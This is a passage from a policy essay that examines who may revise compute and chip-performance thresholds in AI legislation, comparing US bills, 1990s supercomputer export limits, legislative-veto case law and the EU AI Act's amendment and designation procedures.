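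The approval requirement also may not cover decisions about what counts toward the threshold. S. 2938 does not say whether fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or synthetic data count toward the 10^26 operations, and its separate definition of "computing power" adds to the confusion by including the resources used to deploy and run models. The Energy Department would have to decide what counts before it could run the program, but it is unclear whether that decision would amount to a new definition. If it did not, the department could exclude everything except pretraining on its own authority, even though lowering the threshold by a tenth would take an act of Congress.

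A measure can wait a long time in Congress. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no action on that bill after September 29, 2025, when it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce S. 2938 if it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A resolution approving a new definition would face the same deadline.

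### A power to raise the threshold but not to lower it

Within two months, Obernolte departed from the advisory design in his next bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, but changes the tests of company size.

| Tier | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a frontier model; more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Has begun training a frontier model; no revenue test |
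| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For very large developers, a licensed outside organization would also assess whether the framework and other safeguards were adequate.

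The new tests would change who faces the heavier duties. The June draft would not cover a start-up that trained a frontier model, earned $20 million a year and spent $2 billion over three years, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. A company that earned $900 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years would be large under the June draft but not under the FRONTIER Act. The spending test makes sense for laboratories funded mainly by investors. It counts spending however a company records it in its accounts, which closes an obvious loophole.

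Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation, after public comment. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published. The bill does not give the Under Secretary power to lower the threshold or the dollar amounts, so Congress would have to do that.

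This arrangement is sensible for the dollar amounts, since inflation brings smaller companies into a tier over time and an official can correct for it. It is harder to defend for compute. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But an Under Secretary who found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to leave the threshold at 10^26 and wait for Congress.

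Under this arrangement, a company that wanted a looser rule would have to persuade only one official, while anyone who wanted a tighter one would have to persuade Congress. One argument for the asymmetry is that imposing duties on a company is a graver step than removing them, so lawmakers may reasonably want to keep that step for themselves. Developers could also rely on the threshold not falling during a training run. But efficiency gains are most likely to require lowering the threshold, and that change would have to go through the slower procedure.

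The counting method could change to include more training or less. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's total includes any "substantial modification" the developer makes after the original training, and the Under Secretary would write the criteria for what counts as substantial. Narrow criteria could leave out some later training, but the effect on the count is uncertain because the bill defines the term mainly by changes in how a developer releases a model.

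The bill is much stricter about the methods of the organizations that assess developers. An organization applying for a license must explain how its benchmarks and metrics will keep pace with changes in the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the license if progress makes the organization's methods obsolete. The bill provides no comparable remedy if progress leaves the compute threshold too high.

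### Expiry dates

Lawmakers can force themselves to revisit a metric by giving the law an expiry date, known as a sunset. The testing program in S. 2938 would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. A compute threshold could become outdated well before then. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 after seven years, less than the small model uses in the European Commission's worked example. That trend can't be relied on for so long, but even a twofold yearly gain would cut the requirement to about 7.8 × 10^23. The three-year sunset in the Great American AI Act draft would bring the question back to Congress much sooner.

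An expiry date also changes who gains from delay. Without one, a threshold stays in force until those who want to change it assemble a majority. If the whole program lapses without a vote, its supporters need the majority instead, and opponents can demand a higher threshold or lighter duties in exchange for renewing it. An expiry date can therefore lead the legislature to make a new decision that weakens the rule.

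The effect of a sunset clause depends largely on what expires. The Great American AI Act draft also contains a section on bringing state laws about AI model development under federal control. If a limit on state laws lapsed, states could apply their own definitions again, and companies that preferred a single national rule would have a reason to seek renewal. If the companies' duties lapsed instead, the same companies might be content to let the date pass. A sunset clause works best at forcing an update when both sides would lose something by missing the deadline. The expiring threshold in SB 1047 put little pressure on anyone because the old figure remained the default.

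Drafters could also have the rule tighten automatically after a deadline. A statute might keep the threshold at 10^26 for two years and then lower it to 2 × 10^25 unless the legislature voted for another figure. Companies that wanted the higher threshold would then have to argue for it in public. As with any timetable, the drafters would have to guess the second figure in advance, but the legislature would consider it soon enough to correct a bad choice.

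### A list of dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most areas, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Delays in staffing or rulemaking would therefore prolong the pause, and Congress could extend it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. An administration that disliked the pause would have an incentive to staff the department quickly and write undemanding rules.

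The bill adds a metric defined in words. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, any one of which is enough for a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, adds the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

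Since the list is part of the bill's definitions, removing a trait would ordinarily take another act of Congress. Adding one might not require an act, because the general words "could lead to" are broad enough to cover traits the sponsors did not list. If a court read the six listed traits as examples, prosecutors could rely on a seventh without an amendment.

The listed traits also leave a lot to interpretation. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research is open to argument. The article points out that "automate" needs no such judgment, and that the bill's sponsors described current models as able to automate research. On that reading, the bill would ban leading models already in use. The main advantage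 of a trait described in words over 10^25 is that it does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But whoever enforces the law would decide much of its scope, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that September, covered AI able to "match or exceed" human performance. Roll Call describes the later bill as covering AI that "exceeds" it. If Roll Call's wording is exact, then in under three weeks that part of the ban stopped covering systems that only equal humans. Legislators can rewrite a metric very quickly while it is still a proposal, as Obernolte did with his revenue tiers, and become slow only once it is law.

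### Drift, lobbying and the record of legislatures

The best reason to let only lawmakers change a metric is that it determines who faces serious penalties. This reason is stronger when the penalty is a prison term or a fine of $1 million a day than when the rule only requires developers to publish a report. Unlike an under secretary or a standards committee, lawmakers answer to voters, and changing a statute leaves a public text and usually a recorded vote. A company that wants a convenient redefinition has to find a legislator to sponsor it. Developers also benefit, because they can fund a long training run without fearing that an official will change the threshold halfway through.

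These protections cover deliberate changes but not drift. A company that wants to avoid the rule may not need to ask for a change, because delay lets it do so. The same delay hurts small developers whose training budgets grow past the threshold.

Congress has a poor record of acting on AI at all. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the ban was unlikely to pass and that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Casar has since turned to what he calls a "skinny bill", limited to AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republicans in the next Congress. A narrow bill is a sensible way to pass a first law, but we can infer less from it about whether Congress would return every year or two to adjust the numbers.

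Congress can take decades to update a technical standard written into law. In the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, it set a fuel economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for new cars from the 1985 model year. It did not legislate a higher one until the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The Transportation Department had some power to change the figure in the meantime, but for several years Congress barred it from spending money on an increase. AI models improve far faster than cars did, so any compute threshold left unchanged for 32 years would be meaningless.

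Congress moved faster on banks, and in the opposite direction. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to some banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had urged lawmakers to raise the original threshold, failed in March 2023 with assets of about $209 billion. People disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it. There were also reasonable arguments for raising the threshold, since the original one had covered regional banks that posed little danger to the financial system. Congress made the change publicly, by recorded vote, but a regulated company still argued successfully for a threshold above its own size.

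Two cases are too few to show how often Congress updates technical numbers, and both come from industries with long-established lobbies. They do suggest that a vote is a better safeguard against secrecy than against influence. Lobbyists can also press members to attach unrelated changes to a bill that corrects a threshold, such as changes to the duties, the penalties or the list of exempt companies. SB 1047 lost its equivalence test in this kind of bargaining. Supporters of an AI statute may therefore keep a number they know is out of date rather than risk the rest of the statute by asking the legislature to fix it.

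## Notice periods and legislative vetoes

A legislature can also let the executive change a metric after explaining the change to lawmakers and waiting a set period. The new figure then takes effect unless the legislature has blocked it. Congress used this method for American supercomputer exports, the closest precedent for a legal threshold on computing power that officials had to keep raising.

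### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s, an American company needed a license to export a computer faster than a set limit, because foreign governments could use such machines to simulate nuclear explosions, break codes or manage a battlefield. The US government measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

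In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For the countries of concern, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, it set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Exporters had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had, according to *Export Controls* (1999), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. This went wrong within two years, when exporters shipped computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory (GAO, 1998).

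Congress responded in the defense authorization act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. Anyone planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern now had to notify the Commerce Department. If that department or the Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report that covered three subjects:

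- how widely foreign suppliers offered computers between the old level and the new one
- every militarily significant use of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on national security

President Clinton sent the first such report in July 1999, and there were four more increases by January 2002. The table shows the licensing limit for civilian buyers in countries of concern. In 2000, the government stopped treating military buyers separately, so the later figures apply to both groups.

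| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The notification level also rose, from 2,000 to 6,500 in early 2000 and to 12,500 that August. The administration announced the second round of increases on February 1, 2000, just as the first 180-day wait ended. That round took effect on August 14, and the next announcement came on August 30. The wait had become the main limit on how fast the figures could rise.

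In October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The 120 days that McLoughlin and Fergusson give as the earlier figure was the notice required for taking a country off the list of concern. The amended act (*50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*) does not count days when either chamber is away because Congress has adjourned at the end of a session, so a President cannot use up the period during that break.

### Corrections and concessions

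The computer industry pressed for higher limits throughout. Trade groups argued that foreign manufacturers would fill any order an American company had to refuse, and that export earnings paid for research the American military depended on. Sales to China were modest, at least at first. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China bought $780 million worth of American computers and components in 2004, about 3% of such exports.

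The increases of 1999 and 2000 look like corrections. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original notification level would soon have covered ordinary office machines. Over the whole period from 1996 to 2002, the limit rose 27-fold, while the world's fastest computer became roughly 40 times faster.

The increase of January 2001 is harder to defend. Clinton tripled the limit in his last days in office, less than five months after announcing the previous increase. He said he would prefer to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. He had good reason to distrust the standard, but a President who considers a control pointless can nearly repeal it by raising the limit.

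The 2002 increase seems to have been set to fit a product. Intel's new Itanium processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server design with 32 of them came to 190,000, exactly the new limit. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration expected such servers to flood the market in early 2002 and other countries to sell them if Americans did not. If that was right, the increase was a correction made slightly early. But the new limit was also very convenient for the industry, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the report to Congress did not adequately justify it. On balance, the increase was a concession to the industry, though the reason for it was partly sound.

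More generally, GAO found that the executive had looked mainly at which computers were available abroad and had not properly assessed what foreign armed forces could do with them. Wide availability suggests that a control will fail, but it does not show that the computers are harmless. Engineers designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, far below every limit in the table.

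### A new unit and a looser limit

MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a buyer could do. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast a machine fetched data from memory or exchanged it with other machines. A buyer could link many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that approached a supercomputer's performance. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark. By 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all wanted to drop it. Its defenders replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and that no clear alternative existed.

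The government replaced it in 2006, more than ten years after its own study had rejected it. On February 3, President Bush told Congress that he was adopting a formula called adjusted peak performance:

APP = Σ (W × R), added up over all the processors in the machine.

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 2.5 teraflops on non-vector processors.

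The old limit of 190,000 and the new limit of 0.75 were in different units, so comparing the numbers couldn't show whether the limit had become looser. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) tested this by applying the new limit to old cases. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions. Under the new limit, exporters could sell 28 of them to countries of concern without a license or conditions. The President's report had not mentioned this.

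GAO also could not establish why the agencies chose 0.75 over the other figures they considered. They had relied partly on a public ranking of 500 supercomputers that used figures reported by the machines' owners. Commerce replied that officials had checked the ranking against Defense Department test data, but Commerce did not document how many machines they checked. Defense added that listing every military use was impractical in a fast-moving field. That was a fair criticism of the statute, but the executive had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

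The new metric was therefore an overdue correction, but the agencies had also used it to loosen the limit without proper justification. A statute could make this harder by requiring any proposal for a new metric to list the recent cases that would move in or out of scope. If a regulator replaced training compute with pretraining loss, for example, it would have to name the existing models that the new threshold would no longer cover. Such a list would be much easier to prepare, and for a legislator to understand, than an inventory of every military use.

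Congress let all of these changes take effect and kept the system in place. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 requirements.

### INS v. Chadha

The 1998 act gave Congress time to respond to an increase but no special power to block one. Before 1983, about 200 statutes contained some form of legislative veto, a stronger power that let one chamber, both chambers or even a committee cancel an executive decision without the President's signature.

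The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a suspension, and the House overruled Chadha's in December 1975. The Court held that the House's resolution was legislative in effect because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution requires a legislative act to pass both chambers and go to the President, and the resolution had done neither. The same reasoning rules out a veto by both chambers if the President has no part in it.

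Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the veto had let Congress delegate broad powers without losing control of them. Without it, he wrote, Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or leave the final decision to the executive. That choice is especially hard for capability metrics because they go out of date quickly.

Waiting periods remained valid after the ruling. The Court distinguished them from vetoes because they only give Congress time to pass a law in the ordinary way. Congress could also still disapprove a decision by joint resolution, which passes like an ordinary bill.

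The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies that method to most federal rules. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, and a major rule, broadly one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, generally waits 60 days before taking effect. For a limited time, the Senate can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless Congress authorizes it.

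The bar on reissuing substantially the same rule could make a compute threshold hard to update. Suppose an agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^25, and Congress strikes the change down as too strict. If the agency then tries 4 × 10^25, a developer can argue that the new rule is substantially the same as the old one. Given that risk, the agency might prefer to keep an outdated threshold.

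Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, so Congress has mainly used the act after a change of president. Congress overturned one rule in the act's first twenty years, in 2001, and sixteen in 2017 and 2018, nearly all issued under Obama. The act probably would not apply to a limit that the President sets personally, as Clinton did in January 2001, because courts do not treat the President as an agency.

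### When Congress does nothing

The table shows what happens to a proposed change under the old veto, disapproval and required approval. S. 2938 would use required approval for its definition of covered systems.

| | One-chamber veto (unconstitutional since 1983) | Joint resolution of disapproval | Joint resolution of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | Change takes effect | Change takes effect | Old metric stays |
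| One chamber opposes the change | Old metric stays | Change takes effect | Old metric stays |
| Both chambers oppose it, the President supports it | Old metric stays | Change takes effect unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | Old metric stays |

An approval requirement restores much of the power that each chamber lost in *Chadha*, since either one can block a change by not voting for it. It also blocks good corrections that Congress doesn't find time to consider. A disapproval procedure lets those corrections take effect, but if the President vetoes a resolution disapproving a convenient redefinition, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and 34 senators can sustain the veto if every senator votes.

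Arms exports show how rarely disapproval succeeds. The executive must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which stopped a sale. In 2019, both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

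Congress has more influence over an arms sale before the formal notice. The State Department privately tells the relevant committees about a planned sale, usually 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a committee's chair or senior opposition member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally delays the formal notice until it has settled the objection.

Holds have no legal force, but a department that ignores one risks losing the committee's cooperation on other matters. If the same custom developed for capability metrics, a few members could stall a change without a public vote or a stated reason. That might prevent a bad redefinition, but a company that wanted to keep an outdated threshold would need to persuade only one of those members.

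### Congressional review of AI chip exports

Congress is close to applying the arms-sales model to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban a few months later. In December, it announced it would also allow sales of the much more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, and the Commerce Department issued rules for those sales in January 2026. None of these decisions had to wait for congressional review.

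Representative Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in the House that December. Its main metric is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is that figure divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters. The bill covers data-center chips that meet any of these tests, as well as those already on certain export-control lists:

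- total processing performance of at least 4,800
- at least 2,400, with a density of at least 1.6
- at least 1,600, with a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth between chips of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

Exporting a covered chip to China or another country of concern would require a license and 30 days' notice to two congressional committees. Later versions of the proposal would also ban these exports for chips with a total processing performance of at least 21,000, and for chips with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21.

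Based on the manufacturers' published speeds, the H20 scores about 2,370, the H200 about 15,800, the MI325X about 20,900 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 36,000. The ban would therefore begin just above the fastest chip the administration had agreed to sell, much as the 2002 limit matched the Itanium server. The H20 falls just short of the second processing test because Nvidia designed it to stay below earlier limits, but the bill would still cover it because its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second. To discourage similar designs, later versions of the bill would also ban any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets one of the three processing tests.

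The versions differ on who may change these thresholds and on what Congress can do about a license. The table compares Mast's original bill with the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) and the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered for the House defense bill in June. In each version, the lock on the thresholds starts when the Commerce Department sends Congress a required strategy on AI or chip exports.

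| | House, December 2025 | Senate, April 2026 | House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds locked for | 18 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Who may then change them | A Commerce under secretary, if an interagency committee approves by majority vote | The same official and committee | The same official and committee |
| Role of Congress in a threshold change | None | Consultation 30 days before it takes effect | Consultation 30 days before it takes effect |
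| Role of Congress in a license | 30-day review, with a fast-track resolution to block it | 30 days' notice only | 30-day review, with a resolution but no fast track |

In both House versions, Congress would have more control over a single license than over the thresholds that decide which chips need one. An administration that wanted to avoid sending licenses to Congress could wait for the lock to end and then raise the thresholds. The later versions allow a change only if it has no adverse effect on national security, but the executive would make that judgment itself. They do fix the formulas for calculating processing performance and density as they stood on January 1, 2026.

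The review period also has a flaw. The June text doubles the notice to 60 days for licenses submitted between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer recess. But the clause on blocking resolutions still refers to a resolution enacted within 30 days. Congress could pass a separate law after that, but the extra month would add little to the special procedure.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had secured the bill's inclusion in the Senate's annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described that move as part of a package of three export-control measures. Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the package on December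 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the package needed. The package would ban sales of chips in the B200's class for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the rules for changing the thresholds may differ from those in earlier versions. The package could still fail. A year earlier, Congress dropped a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

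### How long the wait should be

Khawam considers 30 days too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated export, and a change of metric is at least as hard to evaluate. The supercomputer case suggests that the wait should at least be long enough for Congress to read an independent assessment before a change takes effect. GAO published its review of the July 1999 justification that November, during the 180-day wait. After Congress cut the wait to 60 days, GAO's reviews came too late. Its 2002 review appeared in August, five months after the increase took effect, and its 2006 review appeared almost five months after the President's report.

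A long wait does more harm when a regulator is trying to tighten a rule. The table shows how much of the original compute a developer would still need after each wait to reach the same capability.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 94% | 89% | 71% |
| 3× | 91% | 83% | 58% |
| 10× | 83% | 68% | 32% |

At a threefold yearly gain, a lower threshold that was right when announced would be about 1.7 times too high after 180 days. Developers could also use the delay to release models before the new duties began. If the change loosens the rule, the delay only keeps some companies under their existing duties for a few more months.

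The two kinds of change therefore need different waits. For a loosening, 180 days is reasonable if GAO must report within the first 120 and Congress is guaranteed a vote before the period ends. Without the report and the vote, the extra time achieves little, as the increases of 1999 and 2000 showed. For a tightening, 30 days is enough. Because developers plan large training runs months ahead, a statute can give runs already under way a short grace period.

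## The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold

The European Union has the kind of legislative veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, changes the AI Act's threshold, either the elected European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block the change without passing a law. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024 and has faced requests to do so since at least mid-2025, but the threshold is still 10^25.

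### What the Act asks for

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities, so exceeding the threshold is evidence that a model belongs in a category the law defines in other terms.

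Under Article 51, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission's *General FAQ* treats this as a duty and says the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and Article 51 sets no date for a review.

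The Act also doesn't specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Recital 111 of its preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to adjust it. These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. The phrase "state of the art" supports raising it, because a model just above 10^25 now uses less than a tenth as much compute as the largest models.

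### How much the Commission may change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". Only the legislature can settle the essential ones. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice explained the difference when it annulled rules for border patrols at sea. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, among other powers, and the Court held that granting such powers involved political choices reserved for the legislature.

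A compute threshold looks non-essential by that standard. The legislature made the political choice when it put extra duties on the most advanced models, and officials use the number to apply that choice. Raising the threshold to 10^26 or lowering it to 5 × 10^24 should therefore be lawful if the Commission can connect the change to the state of the art. But the Commission could not use a delegated act under Article 51 to remove the duty to report incidents. A threshold so high that no model reached it would also be vulnerable in court, since it would largely cancel the presumption the legislature enacted.

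The Commission could probably add a benchmark test alongside the compute threshold, but it would probably need new legislation to replace compute with another metric, such as pretraining loss. Article 51 lets the Commission amend thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. In a 2016 case about transport funding, the Court held that a power to supplement a law lets the Commission fill in details but not alter what the law already says.

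### How Parliament or the Council can object

*Article 97* sets out the procedure for a delegated act:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the national governments.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. The act takes effect if neither objects. It can do so early if both say they won't object.

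A change therefore normally takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it, and the Commission also needs time to prepare it before adoption. Six months is about as long as the 180 days that Congress once required for supercomputer limits.

Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720 regardless of how many vote. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Absences and abstentions therefore help the Commission. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so with a few smaller allies they could stop the Council from blocking a change they supported.

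A dispute over energy shows how hard these majorities are to reach. The EU's "taxonomy" defines which investments count as environmentally sustainable, and in 2022 the Commission added certain nuclear and gas plants by delegated act. Some new gas plants could qualify with direct emissions of up to 270 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, although the Commission's expert advisers had recommended a limit of 100 grams for life-cycle emissions. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object, short of the 353 needed, and 328 voted against. The Council did not object either. Austria challenged the act, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

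Supporters of the gas limit argued chiefly that gas would replace coal. Still, the Commission had loosened a technical criterion against expert advice, with backing from large member states, and the veto did not stop it. The veto probably wouldn't stop a higher compute threshold with the same backing either.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, by the same majorities. Delegated acts already in force would stand, and the threshold would stay where it was until someone changed the law. Unless revoked, the power lasts five years from August 1, 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before each period ends, so the first report is due by about the start of November 2028.

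### Nobody can easily make the Commission act

Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council can reject a new threshold but can't write one themselves. Setting one through ordinary legislation is also difficult for them, because in most fields only the Commission can formally propose an EU law. They can ask for a proposal or amend one the Commission has already made.

Courts have occasionally ruled against the Commission for failing to act. A law on biocides required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Sweden won because the law set a deadline. A government that sued over Article 51 would have to persuade a court that a new threshold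 had become "necessary", which is much harder to prove.

### Changing who is covered without changing the number

The Commission has other ways to change which models face the heavier duties, and Parliament and the Council cannot veto most of them.

| Route | Effect | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold | Widens or narrows the whole group | Commission | Parliament or Council can object |
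| Designation | Adds one model | Commission | Provider can seek reassessment after six months; EU courts |
| Rebuttal | Removes one model | Commission, at the provider's request | Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change; EU courts |
| Guidelines on counting compute | Widens or narrows the whole group | Commission | EU courts can reject its interpretation |

Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have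 access to it. The other criteria have no minimums or weights, so the Commission has wide discretion. It can also amend the criteria, but only by a delegated act.

Designating models individually lets the Commission cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. If a developer matched a leading model with one-fiftieth of the compute, the Commission could designate the new model and leave the 10^25 threshold unchanged. But the Commission first has to find out about the model and then justify each designation separately. The provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

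Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission then decides whether to investigate, and the panel cannot designate a model itself.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Providers often know before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for actual or forecast benchmark results. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because it sees them as a response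 to the risk, not evidence that the risk was never there. The duties for systemic-risk models continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. As those models improve, rebuttal becomes easier for a model with any given level of capability. Suppose two companies train equally capable models with 2 × 10^25 operations, one in 2023 and one in 2026. The first model would have been close to the frontier, while the second would have a good case for rebuttal. Rebuttal can therefore work like a relative threshold that officials apply to one model at a time, and it has the same weakness as one.

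Rebuttals are also less public than amendments. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not a list of the models whose rebuttals it has accepted or its reasons for accepting them. If the Commission began to accept most rebuttals for models below 10^26, it would in effect raise the threshold without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

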